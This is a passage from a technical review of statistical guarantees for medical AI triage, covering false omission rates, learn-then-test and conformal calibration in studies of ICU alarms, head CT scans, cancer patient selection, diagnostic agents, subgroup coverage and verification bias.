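With a 2% limit, only the threshold that clears 500 patients passes. For the miss rate, a hospital can safely start at the lowest threshold and stop at the first failure. If it did the same for the false omission rate, it would stop immediately. It also can't start from a rule that clears nobody. That rule has a miss rate of zero, but its false omission rate is zero divided by zero, which *The Dutch Draw* (2022) leaves undefined.

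Angelopoulos removes the changing denominator by giving every patient a loss. Let r be the limit on the false omission rate. A cleared patient has a loss of 1 if diseased and 0 if healthy, and a patient who is not cleared has a loss of r. The average loss is at most r exactly when the false omission rate is at most r. The difficulty is that when the threshold rises past a patient's score, that patient's loss rises from r to 1 if the patient is diseased but falls from r to 0 if the patient is healthy.

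Standard conformal risk control does not cover losses that can move in both directions, so Angelopoulos adds a penalty for instability. His average guarantee limits the error rate to r plus

2 × max(r, 1 − r) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration patients, healthy ones included, and K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one patient is left out. If r is 2%, n is 1,000 and K averages five, the penalty is about one percentage point, or half the limit. The general bound that Aldirawi and colleagues prove would allow a much larger excess.

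There are also high-confidence bounds that cover every threshold at once. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* gave distribution-free bounds for learned classifiers in 2009, though its consistency results would require excluding classifiers that call too few cases positive or too few negative. Vemuri and Srebro (2020), in *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds*, derive a band around the whole curve of negative predictive values. The band widens as the rule clears fewer patients. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, it extends 6.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate when the rule clears half of them, and 32 points when the rule clears a tenth.

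Those margins are far too wide for a limit of 1% or 2%. A hospital gets a much smaller margin if it lists 100 thresholds in advance and applies the exact bound with a Bonferroni correction. If one threshold clears 5,000 patients, 25 of whom are diseased, the corrected upper bound is about 0.9%, only 0.4 points above the observed rate. This method is called learn-then-test, and its margin widens as the list of thresholds grows.

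### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured that tradeoff on 5,037 alarms from bedside monitors in three US hospitals. The alarms were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be life-threatening, and experts had judged 1,441 genuine and 3,596 false. Silencing an alarm corresponds to clearing a patient, and the guarantee bounds the fraction of silenced alarms that are genuine.

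The model gives each alarm a probability of being genuine and a score for how reliable the recorded signals are. The system silences an alarm if the probability is low enough and the reliability high enough. It keeps alarms with a high probability and defers the rest to a person. Combining 59 probability thresholds with 15 reliability thresholds gave 885 candidate policies. A simpler version that ignored reliability had 59 policies.

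With 885 candidate policies and 95% confidence overall, each policy must pass at the 0.006% significance level. Certifying a 5% limit then requires at least 191 silenced alarms, even if none of them is genuine, compared with 59 for a single policy fixed in advance.

They divided the alarms into five parts, used each in turn for evaluation, and trained the model from three random starting points each time, for a total of 15 runs. In the main analysis, they used about 1,555 calibration alarms both to choose the policy and to certify it, as learn-then-test allows. In a stricter held-out analysis, they chose the policy on one half of these alarms and tested it on the other.

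| Limit | Candidate policies | Runs certified | Runs certified, held-out | False alarms silenced | Genuine share of silenced alarms | Genuine alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 885 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 37.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 57.3% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 885 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 87.6% | 6.8% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 59 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 88.9% | 7.2% | 17.2% |

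The last three columns are averages from the main analysis, which counts a run without a certified policy as zero because it silences nothing. No run certified a 2% limit. The reliability score did not help, because the simpler version certified at least as many runs and silenced more false alarms.

On the benchmark's official split, which has 482 test alarms, all three training runs certified the 5% limit. The simpler version silenced 256 to 265 alarms per run, including one to three of the test set's 137 genuine alarms. But the exact bound assumes that alarms are independent, and these data average more than two alarms per recording.

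### How far the two rates diverge

The 15 runs evaluated each genuine alarm three times, once per training seed, for a total of 4,323 evaluations. With 885 candidates, the policies certified at 10% silenced 10,138 alarms, of which 690 were genuine. These made up 6.8% of the silenced alarms, well within the limit, but 16% of all genuine alarms. Under the 5% limit, the policies silenced 105 genuine alarms (2.4%), less than a sixth as many, partly because four runs silenced nothing.

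The 10% policies could have silenced more genuine alarms than they did. False alarms outnumber genuine ones by five to two here, and the policies silenced nearly nine in ten of the false ones. If a policy silenced as many false alarms and genuine alarms made up the full 10% of those it silenced, it would silence about 1,050 of the 4,323 genuine alarms, or 24%. Syed and Yasaei recognize the problem and ask readers to judge their claims at the 5% limit.

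A stricter limit on the same rate would address this indirectly. The hospital could instead add a requirement that a policy silence at most 5% of genuine alarms, and test both requirements using the larger of the two p-values. The calibration data include about 445 genuine alarms. With 885 candidate policies, a policy could silence at most six of those alarms and still pass, so many of the policies that Syed and Yasaei certified would probably fail.

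### Why testing in a fixed order found nothing

Fixed-sequence testing would have avoided the correction. Higher thresholds silence more alarms, which suggests testing the thresholds in order. Syed and Yasaei tried an early version that started at the lowest threshold, and it certified none of 45 combinations of run and limit. In 15 of 18 runs, including the three on the official split, the lowest threshold silenced no alarms, so the upper bound on the error rate was 100% and the procedure stopped at its first test.

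The passing thresholds lay in the middle of the range, as in the invented example above. With the correction for 59 thresholds, 17 of the 18 runs had at least one passing threshold, but the lowest threshold passed in only one run and the highest in none. Starting from the highest threshold therefore looks unpromising too, although Syed and Yasaei did not test that order without the correction.

### Choosing how many policies to test

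A longer list is more likely to include a good policy, but each added policy makes the test stricter for the others. Syed and Yasaei repeated the held-out analysis with lists of different lengths. At the 5% limit, a list of three probability thresholds certified 1 run of 15, eight thresholds certified 6, thirty certified 7, fifty-nine certified 6, and the full list of 885 policies certified 1.

They then used the data to choose the list. For each list, they found the policies that passed the corrected test on the first half of the calibration alarms and counted the false alarms the best one silenced. They kept the list with the highest count and tested its best policy on the other half. This certified a policy in 8 of 15 runs, compared with 1 for the fixed list of 885 policies, and silenced 1.4% of genuine alarms.

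The certificate is valid because the second half of the alarms was not used to choose the list or the policy. But Syed and Yasaei devised the method after seeing the long list fail, and it beat the best fixed list by only one run. At the 10% limit, it certified 10 runs and the long list certified 12.

The final test needs no correction because it covers a single policy on new data, and the selection does not need one for the result to be valid either. In the seven runs that failed at 5%, no policy from any list had passed the corrected test on the first half. All eight policies that passed the corrected test also passed the final one. The selection was probably stricter than necessary, and choosing a policy with a modest safety margin might have certified more runs.

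Dropping the correction is riskier when the same alarms are used both to choose a threshold and to certify it. Syed and Yasaei compared three ways of choosing among 59 thresholds with a 5% limit. Choosing the threshold that silenced the most alarms while keeping the observed rate within 5% led to a rate above the limit on new alarms in 10 of 15 runs. Using the exact bound without a correction did so in 3 of 14 runs, and learn-then-test in none of 14. They project that certifying the 5% limit in every run would take about 2,000 calibration alarms with 59 candidate thresholds and about 4,000 with 885.

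### Triage of head CT scans

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to a model that reads head CT scans. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had built the model to find bleeding inside the skull, but it also picked up other major abnormalities, such as tumors. The procedure labels a scan positive if the model's score is above one threshold and negative if it is below another, and leaves the scans in between undecided. It sets the thresholds with binomial bounds so that both the positive and negative predictive values meet their targets with high confidence.

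They had two data sets of consecutive exams from the hospital. A neuroradiologist with more than 30 years of experience closely reviewed each of the 827 exams in the smaller set. For the 9,122 exams in the larger set, software extracted labels from the written radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist then verified them. They used 3,000 exams from the larger set to fit the procedure, and evaluated it on the rest of that set and on the smaller set.

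The procedure left 14% of scans undecided when the targets were 90% for the positive predictive value and 95% for the negative. It produced 8 false positives, whereas a single cut-off with the same negative predictive value would have produced 233. Another version, with both targets at 95%, left only 4.9% undecided. A stricter target should normally leave more scans undecided, but the two versions converted the model's output into probabilities differently. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe the results at this extreme as unstable because the samples were small.

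Both predictive values met their targets on the larger data set, but the negative predictive value missed its target on the smaller, better-labeled one. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine reports and so probably marked some abnormal scans as normal. Suppose 7% of the scans below a threshold are abnormal, but the reports list only 5% as abnormal. The threshold would appear to meet its target, but a careful expert who relabeled the scans would find the other 2%.

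The paper also claims that the calibrated procedure met its guarantees at every setting, but its own result on the smaller data set contradicts this. Even when the guarantee holds, a negative predictive value of 95% allows one in twenty cleared scans to contain a major abnormality. That may be acceptable for deciding which scans a radiologist reads first, but it is much harder to accept for discharging patients, which the paper suggests as a use.

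The procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues controls the predictive values, although they state their goal as controlling the "false positive rate (FPR)" and the "false negative rate (FNR)" and name their two thresholds after these rates. It does not guarantee that at most 5% of abnormal scans end up in the negative group, as "FNR" taken literally would imply.

### Selecting low-risk cancer patients

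Researchers testing a gentler treatment may want to enroll only patients who are unlikely to die within a few months. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, limit the death rate among selected patients to 10%. This is a false omission rate in which "diseased" means dying before the chosen time. They compare a method that controls this rate with high confidence to one that controls it on average.

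The high-confidence method is learn-then-test with fixed-sequence testing, using two sequences. One starts at a predicted survival probability of 90%, where a well-calibrated model should select a group that meets the limit. The other starts at 95%, in case the model is too optimistic. Each sequence uses half of δ and moves toward thresholds that select more patients until a test fails. Enough patients usually qualify at these starting points to give an informative bound, unlike at the lowest thresholds in the alarm study.

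For each new patient, the average method counts the calibration patients who died within the time horizon and whom the model had rated at least as safe. From this count, it estimates how many deaths to expect among all the new patients with ratings at least that good. It then selects the largest group in which the expected deaths are no more than 10% of the group. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. The threshold can change with the set of new patients under consideration.

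Sesia and Svetnik tested both methods on records of 7,000 Americans with advanced lung cancer, using 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing in each of 100 random splits. The table gives the average number selected out of 1,000, with δ = 10% for the high-confidence methods.

| Time horizon | On average | Learn-then-test | Bound for all thresholds at once | Model without calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
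| 2 months | 883 | 783 | 133 | 836 |
| 3 months | 590 | 375 | 30 | 714 |
| 6 months | 139 | 14 | 4 | 505 |
| 9 months | 17 | 0 | 0 | 396 |

The uncalibrated model selected many patients at the longer horizons, but between 22% and 33% of those it selected at the nine-month horizon died within that time. The death rate is a range because follow-up ended early for some patients. Both calibrated methods correct for the missing follow-up by giving more weight to similar patients with complete follow-up, so their guarantees are only approximate.

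A high-confidence guarantee can mean little when a method rarely selects anyone, as the six-month results show. Learn-then-test selected patients in only 10% of the splits, and when it did, between 10% and 19% of them died within six months. This does not break the guarantee, which with δ = 10% allows the method to select a group whose true death rate is too high in up to 10% of calibration sets. Selecting nobody does not count as an error, so a method that selects patients in only a tenth of calibration sets could choose a group with too high a death rate every time and still meet the guarantee.

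The average guarantee has a similar gap because an empty selection counts as having no deaths. Sesia and Svetnik prove that the false discovery rate equals the death rate among selected patients multiplied by the chance of selecting anyone, averaged over calibration sets. If the method selects someone a third of the time, a false discovery rate of 10% is compatible with a death rate of 30% among the patients it selects. To guard against this, they have the method select nobody unless resampling suggests at least a 90% chance of selecting someone. At nine months, it still selected patients in only 33% of splits, and between 12% and 25% of them died within those nine months.

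The choice between the two guarantees is simpler when selections are common. At two months, the average method selected 100 more patients per 1,000 than learn-then-test did. Raising δ to 50% would close much of that gap, but Sesia and Svetnik advise against it because the guarantee would then leave the death rate uncontrolled in half of cases.

### Agents that decide when to stop testing

The same kind of limit can apply to a whole sequence of decisions. Wu and Rus (2026) studied a language-model agent that diagnoses abdominal pain by requesting one test at a time in *Safe to Stop?*. Their method, CROS, adds a controller that estimates at each step how likely the current diagnosis is to be wrong, then accepts the diagnosis, lets the agent continue, or defers the case to a doctor.

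To pass, a policy must get at most 25% of its accepted diagnoses wrong and diagnose at least 70% of patients itself. The second requirement rules out a policy that achieves a low error rate by deferring nearly everyone. Exact binomial tests must support both requirements, which would give a joint guarantee with 95% confidence.

The data came from 1,834 emergency visits with nine possible diagnoses. A policy that picks one of three stopping rules at random for each patient passed on the 367 calibration cases, where 51 of its 280 accepted diagnoses were wrong. On 367 further cases, it diagnosed 78.5% of patients, and 16.3% of its accepted diagnoses were wrong. Without the controller, the agent diagnosed everyone, was wrong 30.8% of the time, and ordered more than twice as many tests.

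As Wu and Rus acknowledge, this result is not a certificate, because they had already looked at the calibration and evaluation labels while developing the method. The result also depended heavily on which development data were drawn. Across 20 redraws, this type of policy passed only six times, while a simpler one with a single fixed threshold passed 15 times.

More testing did not reliably make the agent more accurate. Its error rate was 28.3% with the patient's history alone and 34.3% after every available test. So a hospital could not assume that a policy of waiting for more results is safer, and would have to evaluate each policy separately.

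Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, use learn-then-test to decide when a language model should answer a medical exam question. Their system samples eight answers and takes a vote. On one set of questions, 100 of the 746 initially unanimous votes were wrong. Because agreement alone was a poor guide, the system scores a unanimous answer by whether the eight explanations support one another and whether the answer survives contrary evidence. With errors limited to 15% of answered questions, it answered 55% of the unanimous ones and got 9.0% of those answers wrong. The limit is guaranteed to hold with high confidence, separately for initially unanimous and initially divided votes.

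### Acting on some patients and deferring the rest

StratCP, a method from Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), also splits patients into those on whom doctors can act immediately and those who need more investigation. For the first group, it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of predictions that are wrong, to a chosen level such as 5%. For each patient in the second group, it returns a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

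The deferred patients are harder cases than average, so a list calibrated on everyone would be wrong too often for them. StratCP therefore calibrates the lists using only calibration patients it would also have deferred. A doctor who sends a deferred patient for further tests then has a guarantee specific to deferred patients.

Zitnik Lab tested StratCP on eye images and brain tumor slides. One task was to identify tumors with a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps determine the tumor type. With a 5% error limit, 4.6% of the mutation calls StratCP selected were wrong, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. Another task was to identify glioma patients who would survive at least 18 months. Of the patients StratCP selected, 95.4% survived that long, compared with 77.7% when the researchers accepted the model's most likely answer. A companion paper, also titled *Act or Defer*,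 applies the method to health records and reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

These studies define errors differently. A wrong IDH call is a false positive, whereas a glioma patient who dies sooner than predicted resembles a missed case. For the stopping agent, confusing two minor conditions counts as much as overlooking a dangerous one.

| Study | Cases acted on | Error limited among them | Type of guarantee |
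|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Yasaei | Silenced alarms | Genuine alarms | High confidence |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Scans labeled negative or positive | Wrong labels, separately for each group | High confidence |
| Sesia and Svetnik | Patients selected as low-risk | Deaths within the time horizon | High confidence or on average, both approximate |
| Wu and Rus | Diagnoses the agent makes itself | Wrong diagnoses | High confidence in theory, not achieved because of reused labels |
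| Wang and colleagues | Questions answered | Wrong answers | High confidence |
| Zitnik Lab | Patients selected for immediate action | Wrong predictions | On average |

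## Does the guarantee hold for every kind of patient?

A certified miss rate is an average over all diseased patients, so a rule can miss some kinds of patient much more often than that rate suggests. For example, if a tenth of heart attack patients arrive without chest pain, a rule with a true miss rate of 5% could miss 30% of them.

| | Diseased | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | 100 | 30 | 30% |
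| Chest pain | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The rule stays within its 5% limit, but 30 of its 50 misses are among the tenth of diseased patients who have no chest pain. The miss rate in that group could reach 50% without breaking the limit, and the rule could miss every patient in a group that made up less than 5% of diseased patients. Calibration data are little help in detecting this because they include few patients from small groups. A hospital with 200 diseased calibration patients would have about 20 without chest pain, and even if the rule missed none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate would be 13.9%.

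Studies of conformal prediction have found such gaps in real data. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, the standard method reached its target coverage overall but fell short in several clinically important groups. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), a skin-lesion classifier met its overall target only because coverage was above the target for ordinary moles. Coverage was below the target for every other class, including melanoma. Calibrating on melanoma patients alone would fix the shortfall for melanoma, but the miss rate could still differ among different kinds of melanoma patient.

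### Separate and overlapping groups

A hospital might want its limit on the miss rate to hold in separate groups, such as age bands, or in overlapping ones, such as women, people over 75 and people with diabetes. Most ambitiously, it might want the limit to hold for each individual patient.

The guarantee is easiest to extend to separate groups, because the hospital can calibrate a threshold for each one as if it were a whole population. Only the groups that need extra caution then receive it. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, found that calibrating by group widened the prediction intervals only for the group with the most extreme errors. If the models had used a single width that was enough for that group, every patient's interval would have been just as wide.

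But every group needs its own cases. With fewer than 19 diseased patients in a group, standard conformal calibration at a 5% miss rate clears nobody in it. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that no deterministic method can do better and still be valid for every distribution if it uses only the group's own cases and ignores their order. The proof assumes that thresholds can take any value in a range.

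Overlapping groups make the shortage worse if the hospital splits them into separate cells. Six yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 64 cells, so 200 diseased patients would average about three per cell. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate a threshold within each original group. Applied to a clinical decision rule, their method clears a patient only if the score is below the threshold of every group the patient belongs to. A woman of 80 with diabetes would have to score below the thresholds for women, for her age group and for people with diabetes. Each group keeps its average guarantee, because the other groups' thresholds can only prevent misses, but patients in several groups become harder to clear.

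### Why no method can protect each individual

An individual guarantee would have to hold among patients with the same findings. A fixed rule treats these patients identically, so it misses either all of the diseased ones or none. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% for every set of findings, the rule could therefore never clear a patient whose findings could also occur in someone with the disease.

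Letting the threshold vary with the calibration sample doesn't help, even though the error rate can then average over samples, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook. Suppose a method guarantees, for every population and every set of findings, that its list of possible answers includes the truth with probability at least 95%. Then in any population where no exact set of findings has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements, the list must include "diseased" for every patient with probability at least 95%. A rule based on that list would clear any given healthy patient at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the findings and clearing 5% of people at random.

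The proof compares two populations that the method cannot tell apart.

1. Pick any set of findings, however reassuring.
2. Imagine a second population that differs only in a tiny fraction ε of patients, who have exactly these findings and are all diseased.
3. In the second population, the promise forces the method to list "diseased" for these findings with probability at least 95%.
4. A calibration set of n patients includes one of the added patients with probability at most nε. If n is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, that is one in a million.
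5. The method therefore almost always sees data that could have come from the first population, so it must behave almost identically there. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the 95% applies to the first population too.

The argument applies to every population of this kind, including well-behaved ones, so a method has to be conservative even when the data look ordinary. It doesn't apply when findings take only a few values. The six PECARN findings for older children have 64 combinations, and with enough patients in each, a hospital could put an upper bound on the risk of disease for each combination separately.

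In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) look for a compromise that protects every conceivable group above a certain size. A crude approach is to make the overall miss rate very low. If it is at most 0.5%, no group that makes up a tenth or more of diseased patients can have a miss rate above 5%. But certifying 0.5% takes at least 598 diseased patients instead of 59 and a much lower threshold. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that distribution-free methods can do essentially no better than this. They get more useful results by protecting only a restricted family of groups, such as patients who resemble one another.

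A hospital can also search for groups in which a rule does badly. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict which patients' lists will leave out the true answer. If it predicts better than a constant guess at the promised rate, coverage is uneven. When a hospital audits a miss rate this way, the second model should use only characteristics such as age and sex, because the full findings determine the score and therefore reveal every miss. Most calibration sets contain only a handful of misses, so a search that finds no weak group would be poor evidence that none exists.

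### How medical papers misread the guarantee

Statisticians know the impossibility result well, but some medical writing implies the opposite. *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalised measures of uncertainty". The list of possible diagnoses varies from patient to patient, but the 95% guarantee applies to the population as a whole, and some patients' lists may contain the correct diagnosis far less often.

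Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, criticizes that commentary and describes three other misreadings. The first is to treat the misfit score as a detector of unusual patients, although it measures only how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. The second is to present some newer methods as robust to population changes without further assumptions. The third is to dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest version fails in subgroups, even though calibration by class or by group can address this.

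Kladny and colleagues warn that doctors and regulators may also overlook how much the average guarantee depends on repeated recalibration or a large calibration set.

### Testing several groups

Suppose a hospital wants a miss rate of at most 5% in each of six separate groups, with 95% confidence. It runs the exact binomial test on each group's diseased patients. Whether it must correct for running six tests depends on how it uses the results.

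The hospital does not need to correct for multiple testing if it uses one threshold for everyone and requires it to pass all six tests. As with joint tests of the miss rate and specificity, a bad threshold would be accepted only if it passed a test it should fail, which happens with a probability of at most 5%.

If the hospital instead gives each group its own threshold, or tests one rule and announces the groups in which it passed, any of the six tests can produce a false certificate, and the chance that at least one does can be as high as 26%. A Bonferroni correction lowers this chance but raises the minimum number of cases.

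| Guarantee for each of six groups | Diseased patients per group, 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 19 | 99 |
| 95% confidence, one threshold passes every test | 59 | 299 |
| 95% confidence, separate verdict for each group | 94 | 477 |

Avoiding the correction lowers specificity. If each of the six groups has 59 cases, the shared threshold cannot be higher than the lowest score among all 354. If the groups are in fact alike, the true miss rate then averages 0.3%, compared with 3.1% if the hospital had certified only the overall rate. When the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, specificity is 22% at the 0.3% miss rate and 55% at the 3.1% miss rate.

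Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show that a group can be too small to support a guarantee. They used image classifiers to choose actions, and on skin-lesion images the serious error was sending a melanoma or squamous-cell carcinoma to routine follow-up. Their calibration data for this error included 302 melanomas and 42 squamous-cell carcinomas. With a 5% limit on the error rate, the claim passed for both cancers together and for melanoma alone, but they refused it for squamous-cell carcinoma, even though none of the 42 patients had received the wrong action.

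Li and Yu compared many candidate policies and judged each group separately, so they ran each test at about the 0.004% level. This put the upper bound for squamous-cell carcinoma at 21.6%. Even a single uncorrected test would have given 6.9%, which is too high. The refusal matters because the combined claim barely limits the miss rate for the rarer cancer. With this mix of cases, that claim would remain true if 40% of squamous-cell carcinomas and no melanomas went to routine follow-up.

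All of these tests require groups defined before calibration. Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, gives an extreme example of what can go wrong otherwise. If a group consists of the patients whose misfit exceeds the calibrated cut-off, the list omits the true answer for every one of them. The same problem can arise less obviously when a system orders tests until a score passes a calibrated threshold, because the threshold then determines who belongs to the group "stopped after the first test". Baghi's remedy is to list in advance complete policies and the groups they could create, then correct for every combination of the two. The hospital may then choose freely among the combinations that pass.

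### Disputed views in gallbladder surgery

Some groups cannot have their own threshold because nobody can identify their members when the rule is in use. The gallbladder-surgery study by Xiang and colleagues concerns one such group, the cases on which experts disagree.

A surgeon who misidentifies the anatomy may cut the bile duct, a rare injury with lasting effects. The critical view of safety guards against this with three criteria. The surgeon must clear fat and fibrous tissue from a triangle of anatomy beside the gallbladder, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the tissue behind it, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. The software analyzes the 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip, then either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. The guarantee needs to limit how often the software confirms an inadequate view.

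The data were 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and a view counted as adequate if a majority marked each criterion. Of the 700 development videos, 495 were inadequate. In 135 of these (27%), one of the three experts had marked all three criteria. Xiang and colleagues call these 135 videos disputed and the other 360 clear.

They model each panel as a random draw from the pool and simplify the label to a majority vote on the whole view. If only 2 of the 20 experts would accept a view, a panel accepts it 1.6% of the time, and 27% of the panels that reject it are split. If 10 would, a panel accepts it half the time, and 79% of the rejecting panels are split. A view that more experts would accept is more likely to be adequate, and more likely to be disputed if the panel rejects it.

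This leads to their main theorem. Among all rules with the same average rate of false confirmation, the most sensitive one confirms the videos that the most experts would accept. Its false confirmations therefore fall on rejected videos that many experts would accept, and no other rule with that average errs more often on disputed videos. A second theorem shows that as software recovers expert opinion with less noise, its error rate on disputed videos never falls. With an average of 10%, for example, cutting the error rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed ones from 21% to 29%.

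The empirical evidence for the second theorem is weaker than its proof. Across 11 versions of the software, the more accurate ones tended to make more errors on disputed videos. The rank correlation was 0.89, but its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92, which includes zero. Of two versions compared on the test videos, the less accurate one did worse.

The remedy is a single threshold that must pass nine tests, each with a 10% limit, with 90% confidence overall. The tests cover all inadequate videos, disputed videos, six groups defined by equipment vendor or country, and confirmations that come before the experts could see an adequate view. Each test needs at least 22 cases. Since everyone gets the same threshold, the disputed videos need to be identified only during calibration.

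### The locked test

Before downloading the labels for the 300 test videos, Xiang and colleagues fixed the protocol, code, models and thresholds, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. They then ran the test once. No outside party timestamped these fingerprints.

| | Standard calibration | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate views falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
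| – disputed | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| – clear | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| Adequate views confirmed in time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

If standard calibration's true error rate on disputed videos were 10%, the probability of eight or more errors would be 3.7%. The certified rule's two errors give a 95% upper bound of 15.3% on its true error rate, so the test alone does not show that this rate is 10% or less.

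The formal guarantee is also only approximate here because videos from the same hospital are not independent, the mix of cases differed between development and test, and the calibration pooled scores from five separately trained models. A later analysis avoided the pooling problem by calibrating each model separately, and again found 8 and 2 errors.

Certifying only the overall rate, even with high confidence, would not have protected the disputed cases. In the development videos, it left false confirmations at 17.8% of disputed videos, compared with 20.7% under standard calibration. Adding the test for disputed videos cut this to 5.2%, but timely confirmations fell from 33% to 11% of adequate views.

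### Is the certified check still useful?

There is a good case for accepting fewer confirmations, because the surgeon has to verify the view anyway. A missing confirmation therefore does little harm, whereas a false one could contribute to an injury. Of the eight disputed videos that standard calibration falsely confirmed, five failed the "two, and only two" criterion, the one most directly tied to misidentification.

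The certified check nevertheless gives the surgeon very little information. It confirms 5 of every 100 views, and only about half of those are adequate. An unconfirmed view has a 19% chance of being adequate, barely below the 21% among all test videos. Xiang and colleagues also tried to certify that at most 30% of confirmations were false, but no threshold passed. They do not claim that the check is clinically useful yet, and they warn that frequent "not yet" signals could cause alarm fatigue.

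A panel of three is a noisy measure of what surgeons in general think, so some of the lost sensitivity may also come from avoiding confirmations that many experts would have accepted. Under the fitted panel model, for software of about this accuracy, a majority of the pool would reject only 56% of the disputed videos that standard calibration confirms.

In a later analysis of the test videos, a rule with an average guarantee for each group confirmed 11 adequate views in time, compared with six for the certified rule, and both rules falsely confirmed two disputed views. But when Xiang and colleagues resampled the development data, 32% of the thresholds calibrated for the average guarantee broke at least one limit, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

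Better software would help more than a different guarantee, because the current software separates adequate views from disputed ones too poorly for any threshold to be both safe and useful. Even the best threshold chosen with hindsight on the test videos could confirm only 24% of adequate views while keeping errors on disputed ones within 10%. Under the panel model, software that predicted exactly how many experts would accept each view could confirm about 66%, although with three votes per video that figure could be anywhere between 39% and 81%.

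## What breaks the guarantee in practice?

Every certificate so far assumes that the reference standard finds the diseased patients, that the calibration patients are independent, and that future patients come from the same population. The binomial calculation uses only the numbers of cases and misses, so it gives the same upper bound whether or not these assumptions hold. A hospital has to check them in other ways.

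### Disease that nobody finds

Doctors often reserve invasive or expensive reference tests for patients who already look ill. If a patient who has the disease seems healthy and goes home untested, the hospital records them as healthy, and the case never enters the diseased calibration set. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, call this partial verification bias. One of their example data sets comes from a study of a breast examination that shines light through the tissue, in which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy.

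Suppose that 10% of diseased patients go undetected and that the rule would miss all of them, because they look healthy to the model too. The hospital certifies a miss rate of 5% using the other 90%. The true miss rate can then be as high as

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 5% = 14.5%,

almost three times the certified limit. Collecting more calibration patients doesn't help, because the same tenth is absent from every sample.

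| Diseased patients who go undetected | True miss rate if the rule misses all of them | If it misses half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 14.0% |

The guarantee fails because diseased patients who go undetected tend to have low scores. If the hospital had instead lost the records of a random tenth of its diseased patients, the rest would still be a random sample and the guarantee would hold.

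Counting healthy patients as diseased is a much safer error. These patients usually have low scores, so the hospital sets its threshold lower than it needs to. Suppose that a tenth of the "diseased" calibration patients are really healthy, and that scores follow the two bell curves from the earlier examples, whose means are two standard deviations apart. With a very large calibration set, a 5% limit then gives a true miss rate of only 1.2%, but specificity falls from 64% to 39%. Even if all the mislabeled patients had high scores, the true miss rate would be no more than 5% / 0.9, or 5.6%.

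*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that calibrating with noisy labels is generally safe, because the noise usually makes conformal prediction more cautious. But its analysis covers errors that depend on the true label and on chance, whereas a doctor's failure to detect disease also depends on how ill the patient looks. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label errors can make calibration by class either too cautious or too lenient. The head-CT triage system that missed its target on carefully labeled scans is an example of the lenient case.

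### Testing some of the patients who were cleared

The direct remedy is to give the reference test to a random sample of the patients the rule clears. *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in a school screening program for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. The program combined a manual examination with a 3D camera and AI software that measures the shape of the back.

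Of 5,026 students, 185 screened positive. All 185 had an X-ray, which confirmed scoliosis in 160. The researchers also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 students who had screened negative and found two more cases. Each of the 300 represents about 16 students who screened negative, so the two cases represent about 32. The program therefore caught about 160 of 192 cases, a sensitivity of 83.2% and a miss rate of 16.8%. Without this correction, it would appear to have caught 160 of 162, a sensitivity of 98.8% and a miss rate of 1.2%.

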